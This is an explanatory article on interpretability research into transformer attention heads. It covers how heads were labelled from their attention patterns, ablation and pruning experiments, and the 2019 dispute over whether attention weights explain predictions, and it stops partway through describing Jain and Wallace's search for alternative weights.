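# What attention heads do: reading roles from attention weights, and the dispute over whether attention explains predictions

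## Attention heads, their weights and the ways to test them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Heads move information between the words of a text. At each word, a head assigns an attention weight between 0 and 1 to every word available to it, and these weights add up to 1. Anyone with access to the model can print the weights as a table or a heat map. From 2018, researchers named heads after the words that the weights fell on (a head that links verbs and their objects became a "direct-object head") and offered the weights on a given text as an explanation of the model's answer.

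*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and suggested in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Some heads in the paper's translation models had weights that seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that such weights mostly fail to explain predictions, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) answered that this argument proved less than it claimed. Much of that dispute, and of the work since, depends on what exactly an attention weight is applied to, so this section explains the mechanics first.

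### Tokens, layers and two kinds of model

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The division can be odd. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the case of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and splits into "R" and "alph" when none does. (The examples below pretend that every word is one token.)

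The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and up to tens of thousands in large models. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, that transforms the vector at each position separately. Information can therefore move between positions only through the heads. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at a position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities.

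Two models, BERT and GPT-2, appear often in this literature. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in masked tokens. Its usual version has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Its input includes a marker token at the start and a separator token after each passage. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next token.

Because the two models are trained on different tasks, their heads can attend to different positions. A BERT head can attend from any position to any other. A GPT-2 head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones, because a model with access to later tokens would just copy the one it was supposed to predict. A BERT head might therefore attend from a verb to an object later in the sentence, while a GPT-2 head can link the two only by attending from the object back to the verb.

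### One head, step by step

Take one head and one position, $i$. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every visible position $j$ by a second matrix to get a key, and by a third to get a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

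$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. They divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto one position, which stalls training. To keep a head from using later positions, the software sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

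As an example, an invented head in a GPT-2-style model processes the sentence "She fed the cat". From "cat", its scaled scores are 0 for "She", 3 for "fed", 1 for "the" and 0 for "cat". Exponentiating these scores gives about 1, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum gives the last row of this table. The other rows, also invented, are calculated the same way.

| From | She | fed | the | cat |
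|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| fed | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – |
| the | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | – |
| cat | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The whole table is the head's attention pattern on this sentence. In BERT the empty cells would hold numbers too.

The weights are only half of what the head does. It uses them to add up the values, and an output matrix then maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream. Since all of these operations are linear once the weights are known, the order does not matter, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result as one sum over positions:

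$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would output if it gave position $j$ a weight of 1. For "cat" in the example, the head adds 0.81 times the transformed vector of "fed", 0.11 times that of "the", and 0.04 times that of each of the other two.

Vaswani and colleagues described the last step differently, as joining the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Each head's contribution can therefore be considered separately.

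"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" splits each attention head into two circuits. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. To separate the two, one can run a model, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

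The separation between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer, in which a head can learn that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", but it has access only to "keep", not to the "in" or "at" from which the head attends. So a head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read their models' weights.

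The separation between where a head attends and what it outputs is complete only within a single head. The output of a first-layer head becomes part of the vectors from which second-layer heads compute their queries and keys, so one head's OV circuit can change where another head attends.

### What an attention pattern can support

Suppose a researcher gets the table above from a real model, with similar rows for hundreds of sentences. Some of the conclusions she might draw from it are much stronger than others.

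If a head's attention pattern puts most of the weight from an object on the verb, then by definition the head takes most of its input at the object from the verb's position. But by the middle layers, the vector at a verb such as "fed" holds information that earlier heads have moved there as well as information about the word itself, and the head may use only what was moved.

She might go on to say what the head contributes, for instance information about which verb governs "cat". For that she needs $f(x)$ as well as the weights. A weight of 0.81 on a transformed vector of almost no length adds almost nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues stress. The vector's direction matters just as much. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV circuit tends to reverse what it receives, possibly to erase information from the residual stream. On a heat map,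 such a head would look the same as one that copies the current token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by both where it attends and what it contributes to the prediction. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The attention pattern can confirm only the first requirement.

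Or she might claim that the model gave its answer because it attended to "fed". This is a claim about the whole network, so even perfect knowledge of the head's output is not enough to establish it. Later layers may not use that output or may cancel it, and other heads may supply the same information.

### Attention on top of a recurrent network

In the 2019 dispute, Jain and Wallace worked mainly with a BiLSTM, not a transformer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter kept to the same design so that the results would be comparable. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text one token at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each step. A BiLSTM, the bidirectional version, makes one pass forwards and one backwards, so the hidden state $h_t$ at each word can carry information from the entire text.

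A single attention layer on top scores every hidden state $h_t$, applies a softmax to get the weights $\alpha_t$, and forms the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. If the task is question answering, it scores each hidden state against a vector for the question. One output layer turns the sum into the prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

Attention in the BiLSTM model is much simpler than in a transformer. For a film review of average length in Jain and Wallace's data, the attention layer produces 179 weights, one per token. BERT produces about 2.4 million for a passage of 128 tokens, because each of its 144 heads has a table of 128 by 128. The BiLSTM model's attention layer also has no value or output matrices, so it adds up the weighted hidden states directly. Only the output layer comes between its attention weights and the prediction, whereas nine more layers follow a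 head in BERT's third layer. If attention weights explain any model's predictions, it seems they should explain the recurrent model's.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem lay in the hidden states. Every word in the text may influence each hidden state, yet a heat map shows each weight as if it applied to a single word. When they tried a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, the weights agreed better with other measures of importance. They listed their focus on recurrent models as a limitation, and it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to BERT or GPT-2. Their suspicion still applies fairly well to transformers, because the vectors after the first layer also mix information from different words.

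### Faithfulness, ablation and patching

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any alternative.

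They add that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell whether it was right would already understand the model. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so researchers can nearly always find a counterexample. A heat map on which "cat" points to "fed" is highly plausible, but we don't know how faithful it is.

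Researchers test what an attention head does by intervening on the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the field as having moved from observing patterns to intervening. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a head's contribution and measure how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for the model. Testing every head of BERT separately takes 144 evaluations. A drop in performance shows that the model relied on the head, but not what it relied on it for. The absence of a drop does not prove that the head was unused,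 because other heads can sometimes compensate.

Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation (any vector the model computes along the way, such as a head's output). The experimenter replaces the activation with the one from a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model first processes "The Louvre is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" with one stored activation in place of its own. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carried information about which landmark the text names. Repeating this for each component shows where that information travels.

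The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer "Rome". Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If both heads are needed, corrupting either one removes the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

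The choice of prompts also affects which components patching finds. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the components that handle the landmark. Swapping the English prompt for an Italian one would pick out those that track the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" would pick out those that select which fact to recall. Patching misses components that respond to none of these differences, even if the answer depends heavily on them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore limit any patching result to the kind of prompts that produced it.

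## Naming heads from their attention patterns, 2018–2019

Researchers first labeled heads using their attention patterns alone. They ran text through a trained model, recorded each head's attention weights, and compared them with grammatical annotations of the same sentences. In 2019 several groups also began to switch heads off, and the results only partly matched the labels.

### Scoring a head against a parse

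A dependency parse links every word in a sentence except one, the root, to the word that governs it, and gives each link a type. In "She fed the cat", the root is "fed". It governs "She" as its subject and "cat" as its direct object, and "cat" in turn governs "the" as its determiner. (Linguists call the governing word the "head" of the other, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

An attention pattern has a similar shape, because each word has a row of weights over the other words. An attention head can therefore serve as a crude parser that needs no training. For each word, the guess at its governor is whichever other word gets the most weight. The head's accuracy on a relation, such as direct objects, is the percentage of guesses that match the annotation. The unlabelled attachment score is the same percentage over all words, whatever the relation.

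A head's accuracy means little by itself, because many grammatical relations in English correlate with word position. An adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attended to the next word would score well at linking adjectives to nouns. The usual check is a fixed-offset baseline, which always predicts the most common offset for each relation. For direct objects, that offset is two words to the left. This finds the verb in "She fed the cat" but not in "She fed the hungry cat", where the word two places before "cat" is "the".

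Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) made an early attempt at this comparison in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*. They took a translation model with 6 layers of 8 heads and built a tree for each sentence from the attention weights. They observed that specific heads mark dependency relations and that lower layers tend to learn more about syntax. But the trees were poor as whole parses, and even the best did not score significantly better than a trivial tree that links each word to its neighbour.

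### Direct objects, determiners and coreference in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) scored heads on one relation at a time. They ran BERT on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated sentences. BERT splits about 8% of these words into pieces, so they added up the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them. They ignored the start and separator tokens and scored each head in both directions, dependent to governor and governor to dependent.

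The table lists the best head they found for each of the selected relations, where "8-10" means the tenth head of layer 8. The example phrases are invented.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* cat | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | fed the *cat* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* fed | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
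| Possessive | *her* cat | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | on the *mat* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | *hungry* cat | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifier | *cat* food | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | *she* fed | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each accuracy is the highest among 144 heads, each tested in two directions, and choosing the highest score biases the result upward. The 0.2-point lead on noun modifiers is therefore uninformative, but this bias can't plausibly explain the 47-point lead on direct objects. BERT was trained without parses, so the match for direct objects and determiners is striking.

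The labels are less precise than the highest scores suggest. Head 4-10 has the top score for passive auxiliaries, ordinary auxiliaries, adjectives and noun modifiers, so naming it after any one of them would leave out most of what its pattern fits. The possessive score depends on a lenient reading of the annotation. In a phrase like "the cat's bowl", the treebank links "cat" to "bowl", but head 7-6 links the "'s" to "bowl", and Clark and colleagues counted that as correct.

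They also tested coreference, where two expressions, such as "the cat" and "it", refer to the same thing. They counted how often the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 did this 65% of the time. Always choosing the nearest mention gave 27%, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word gave 52%, and a small system of hand-written rules gave 69%. The head did relatively well on ordinary noun phrases (58%, against 40% for matching main words), perhaps because it can match synonyms.

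No single head comes close to producing a full parse. The best one is 34.5% accurate over all relations, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word. To measure how much syntax the heads encode together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each word's governor from the attention weights of all 144 heads. It scored 61%, and 77% when it could also adjust the importance of each head to the words involved. A comparable classifier given only the words and the distances between them scored 58%, and one that used a BERT with mostly random weights scored 30%. The attention weights taken together therefore contain a good deal of information about English syntax. But the classifier learned from annotated parses, and what it extracts from the weights may differ from what BERT's later layers extract.

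### The separator token and the no-operation hypothesis

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator tokens, which have no meaning. Most of the passages that Clark and colleagues used were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so evenly spread attention would give the separators about 1/64 of the total.

More than 90% of the attention from separators goes to the separators themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to read, because heads building such a summary should attend broadly from the separator over the passage.

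Clark and colleagues proposed that the separator serves as a "no-op" (no operation), where a head puts its attention weight when its function does not apply. Head 8-10 fits this well, since it attends from direct objects to their verbs and from words other than nouns mostly to the separator. This pattern also matters for the head's label, because the 86.8% accuracy covers only direct objects and would not by itself reveal whether the head made the same kind of link from every other word.

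They checked the hypothesis with gradients, computing how fast BERT's error at predicting masked words would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for these weights become very small, so giving the separator slightly more or less weight hardly affects BERT's output. This supports the hypothesis, but gradients measure only the effect of small changes, and they don't explain how a head can put most of its weight on a token and take almost nothing from it. Kobayashi and colleagues later traced this to the separator's short transformed vectors.

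Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so even an idle head has to put weight on some tokens. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds the same constraint in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A modified softmax reduced the scores of those heads and gave cleaner attention maps.

### Other models and stricter baselines

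Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the exercise on two larger models with 384 heads each, BERT-large and RoBERTa. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained longer and on more data. They added a BERT-large with random weights as an extra baseline. They counted a link as correct in either direction.

Heads again did well on direct objects. The best one in the uncased BERT-large scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for the best fixed offset and 12.9% for the random model. Results were weaker for subjects (60.7%, against 40.4% for the offset), and the best head for adjectives barely beat its baseline (84.0% against 78.7%). RoBERTa's best heads did clearly worse than BERT-large's, scoring 69.3% on direct objects and 74.4% on determiners, compared with 86.4% and 96.3%. Since the two models have the same architecture, a head that fits a label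 well in one model may have no equally good counterpart in another.

Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that parses whole sentences. They treated each attention weight as the strength of a possible link between two words and used an algorithm to find the tree with the greatest total weight. The resulting trees were only slightly better than trivial ones, even though the algorithm received the correct root of each sentence and the baseline did not. They concluded that these models have specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head, and that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax the models have learned. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues found for single heads. Clark and colleagues' classifier scored much higher because it combined all the heads.

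Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, had a limited effect on the patterns. Training the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical made no substantial difference, but training it to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another raised the best score for clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. It also slightly lowered the scores for some short-range relations.

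GPT-2 gives a warning about scores without a baseline. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through its smallest version and measured how much of a head's attention connects words that the parse also connects:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)\, \mathrm{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

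Here $x$ runs over the sentences, and $\mathrm{dep}(x_i, x_j)$ is 1 if the parse links the two tokens and 0 otherwise. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence. That token received 57% of all attention on average, apparently because heads default to it when no other token is relevant, much as BERT's heads default to the separator.

The head with the highest dependency alignment, 0.42, attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Adjacent tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of a dependency link, so always attending to the previous token would produce the same score. Vig and Belinkov identified this by also measuring how much each head's attention pattern varies between texts. This head's pattern varied the least.

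They also extracted the sentences in which each head assigned its highest single attention weights. One head attended from an acronym to the part of the full name that would help predict the acronym's next letters. Another attended from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Most heads captured several types of pattern, so a vivid label based on the top examples may describe only part of what a head does.

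### Switching heads off in BERT

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, began with the overall shape of attention patterns. They sorted about 400 of them by hand into five classes:

- vertical stripes, mainly from attention to the start and separator tokens
- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- a mix of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, from attention within one of two input sentences
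- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

Kovaleva and colleagues then trained an image classifier on these examples and applied it to BERT models they had fine-tuned for various language tasks. Between 32% and 61% of patterns, depending on the task, fell into the heterogeneous class. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could track linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

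Kovaleva and colleagues next looked for heads whose attention reflects meaning. They used FrameNet, a database of annotated sentences that links words to the participants in the situation they describe, such as the buyer and seller in a sale. To keep neighbouring words from dominating, they kept only the 473 sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. Two of BERT's 144 heads gave the annotated links an average weight above the 99th percentile for all heads, though that weight was only about 0.2. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads attend strongly from "agitated" to "He".

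To test whether the models used such heads, Kovaleva and colleagues set all of a head's attention weights to the same value, $1/L$ for a text of $L$ tokens. The head then outputs the plain average of the transformed vectors, without giving any token more weight than another. Disabling either of the two frame heads this way did not reduce accuracy on any task, and they concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on the frame information in these heads.

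That is probably too strong. They disabled the two heads one at a time, and since both track the same links, each could have compensated for the other. The tasks may also have depended little on semantic roles, and the test did not cover masked-word prediction, the task on which BERT learned these patterns. Still, it is a clear case of a head that matches a linguistic relation and whose pattern the model can work without.

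The models for two sentence-comparison tasks did rely on other heads. Both used the same pair, which gave high weight to words that appear in both sentences. Comparing word by word is a sensible strategy for such tasks. On every task, disabling some head improved the result, by up to 1.2 points, and disabling the entire first layer improved the result on one task by 3.2 points. The largest gains came on the two smallest datasets, so they may be partly due to chance.

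### Pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, combined labels and removal in the same models. They trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. Such a model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. They concentrated on the encoder's 48 heads and defined three roles:

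- A positional head puts its maximum weight on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head beats the fixed-offset baseline by at least 10% on subjects, direct objects, adjectives or adverbs.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

Each model had one rare-word head, in the first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences where that token was outside the 500 most common. The syntactic heads' scores depended on the training data. The best verb-to-subject head scored 77% in the subtitle model (baseline 45%) but 45% in a model trained on the WMT dataset, a standard collection of translated text (baseline 35%). Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles require more attention to subjects because they contain far more first- and second-person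 sentences.

Before removing anything, they estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the output word and works backwards, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. A few heads in each layer came out far ahead of the rest, and most of these had one of the three roles. (A later survey by Kadem and Zheng puts positional heads among the least important in these experiments, but the paper reports the opposite.)

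For the pruning itself, they multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right)$$

Training cannot optimise a penalty on the number of open gates directly, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. So they made each gate random and penalised the probability that it is open. The gates nearly always ended up fully open or fully closed, and a larger $\lambda$ closed more of them. They continued training only the encoder and the gates, keeping the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for pruned heads.

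Removing most of the model's encoder heads barely lowered its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely translations match human ones. With 10 of the 48 heads left, the English–Russian model trained on WMT data lost 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model lost 0.25 with 4 heads left. Every role was still present with 17 heads left, and the heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were the last to be removed.

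As the number of heads fell further, however, roles began to "drift", and heads that had been positional started to track syntactic relations as well. The encoder reorganised during pruning, so the final heads are better evidence of which roles a small encoder ends up with than of which heads the original encoder depended on.

### Removing heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining. They tested a large transformer for English–French translation, with 16 heads per layer, and a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single head usually changed little. Of the 96 heads in the translation encoder, only 8 caused a statistically significant change when removed alone, and in four of those cases the translations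 improved.

They then removed all but the best head in a layer. In BERT, this caused no significant loss in performance for any layer. The same was true of most layers in the translation model, but doing this to the last layer in which the decoder attends to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by 13.56, from about 36.

Removing heads from the whole network at once was another matter. To decide the order, Michel and colleagues gave each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is on, and measured how sensitive the model's loss is to that switch, averaged over texts $x$:

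$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

They removed the heads with the lowest values first. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm. Removing more made performance fall sharply. So a model may not work well with most of its heads removed, even if it can do without most of them individually.

Retraining probably accounts for much of the gap between these figures and the result from Voita and colleagues, who removed 38 of 48 heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. When Michel and colleagues pruned only the encoder's heads and kept 20% of them, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. The models and languages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the heads removed in Voita's Russian experiment were useful until the others learned to replace them.

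### What pruning says about the labels

The pruning experiments give the labels some support. Heads with positional and syntactic patterns ranked high in relevance and survived to the end of pruning, which would be unexpected if those patterns had no bearing on translation. Clark and colleagues also concluded that there may be little to explain about some of the heads for which they found no interpretable pattern, because those heads have little effect.

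BLEU measures the quality of the whole translation, so a drop after removing a head does not show what the model used that head for. A small drop does not refute a label either, since Voita and colleagues found several heads that tracked the same relation. A better test of a direct-object label would be whether removing the head causes more mistakes with direct objects in particular.

The evidence also comes from different models. Head 8-10, the best-known direct-object head, is in BERT. Voita and colleagues both labelled and pruned heads in translation models, while Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT without assigning them linguistic roles. A single importance score per head may also be too coarse, because a head's importance can vary with the input. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer work with learned gates in which heads can help or interfere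 depending on context.

Clark and colleagues responded to Jain and Wallace's argument that attention often fails to explain predictions by saying that they wanted to find out what information BERT had learned. They considered it an important finding if a head learned a syntactic relation, "even if that head is not always used" for predictions on a given task. They did not claim that BERT relies on its direct-object head.

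## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions, 2019

Jain and Wallace tested the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They knew of no earlier formal test of it, and they admit that one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability.

### What should be true if attention explains

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Suppose one set of weights highlights "waste" in a film review, another highlights "was", and the model makes the same prediction with either. Then, they argued, there is no more reason to treat the first set as the explanation than the second.

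The argument about alternative weights is the more contentious of the two. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, and *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on this reply to justify using attention weights to explain legal predictions. Jain and Wallace had already considered that there might be several valid explanations, and said that the model should then highlight all of them.

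They trained BiLSTM models with a single attention layer on three kinds of task:

- **Classification.** The models judged the sentiment of single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and of film reviews (IMDB). They also sorted tweets, news articles, hockey and baseball posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, and hospital discharge summaries.
- **Question answering.** In the CNN dataset, the model reads a news article and fills in a name missing from a sentence about it. In bAbI, it reads a tiny artificial story ("Sandra travelled to the garden") and answers a question such as "Where is Sandra?"
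- **Inference.** In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

For comparison, they trained a second set of models with the simpler encoder mentioned earlier, which ignores context.

### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They express that change as a total variation distance:

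$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}\right|$$

Here $\hat{y}_{1c}$ and $\hat{y}_{2c}$ are the probabilities of answer $c$ before and after. With two possible answers, the distance is the size of the change in the probability of either one. If the predicted probability that a review is positive rises from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2.

To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of words in the text and check whether both rankings put the same word of the pair first. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in the opposite order and no ties,

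$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A tau of 0.4 means that the two rankings order 70% of pairs the same way.

The table gives average values for some of the datasets. Where there is a range, the average differed between the classes.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, encoder without context |
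|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

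On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients agree on about 55% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. On IMDB the correlation is statistically significant for nearly every review, mostly because the reviews are long enough for even a weak correlation to be significant.

Jain and Wallace concede that there is no objective standard for how high tau should be if attention is an explanation, and that gradients and deletions are not the ground truth for importance either. They point instead to two comparisons. Gradients and deletions agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average, and attention agrees with them much better in the models without context.

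The better results without context are less surprising once one works out the gradient. Let $z$ be the score that the output layer calculates from the weighted sum, using a vector $\theta$. Since Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed, the effect of word $t$'s input $x_t$ on the score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \quad \text{without context,} \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \quad \text{in a BiLSTM.}$$

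When the encoder processes each word without context, the word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so the two are almost certain to correlate. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ affects every hidden state $h_s$, so its gradient depends on all the attention weights. A word with almost no attention can still strongly affect the prediction through its neighbours' hidden states. Switching to the simpler encoder is not a general solution because it performs markedly worse at question answering.

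Tau also has a weakness, which is that it counts every pair of words equally, even when both have negligible weights. A 179-token review has 15,931 pairs, and 89% of them contain none of the ten words with the highest weights. Two measures could therefore agree on which ten words matter most and still get a low tau if they order the rest differently.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the agreement between attention and gradients with the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the values, so tiny weights count for little. On 20 Newsgroups the average correlation was 0.72, where Jain and Wallace had reported a Kendall tau of around 0.1. The models are not identical, because the LSTM in the 2020 paper reads the text only forward. The correlation was 0.80 on IMDB but only 0.16 on the two-fact version of bAbI.

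Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise from unimportant words might lower tau, but they doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the same noise should also have lowered tau between gradients and deletions. Their reply is reasonable, but I would still put little weight on the 20 Newsgroups figure.

### Shuffling the weights on a film review

Jain and Wallace first tested alternative weights by shuffling the original ones at random among the words of a text while keeping everything else in the model fixed. The median change in the prediction over repeated shuffles was tiny in many cases.

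Jain and Wallace's main example is a review that calls a film a waste of time. The model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive, and its attention falls heavily on "waste", a plausible reason for that prediction. However, the weights agree only weakly with the gradients (tau is 0.29), and shuffling them changes the prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace also constructed a set of weights that highlights "was" instead, and the prediction remained 0.01.

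Because the model was so confident, the shuffled weights may have affected its computation more than the figure of 0.006 suggests. The output layer computes a score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, and near either end even a sizeable change in the score barely moves the probability. Moving the probability from 0.010 to 0.016 takes a change of about 0.5 in the score, which would move an undecided model from 0.50 to 0.62. Even so, the model's classification of the review did not come close to changing.

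### Searching for the most different weights

The weights that highlight "was" came from a deliberate search. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for attention weights as different as possible from the model's own that left the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

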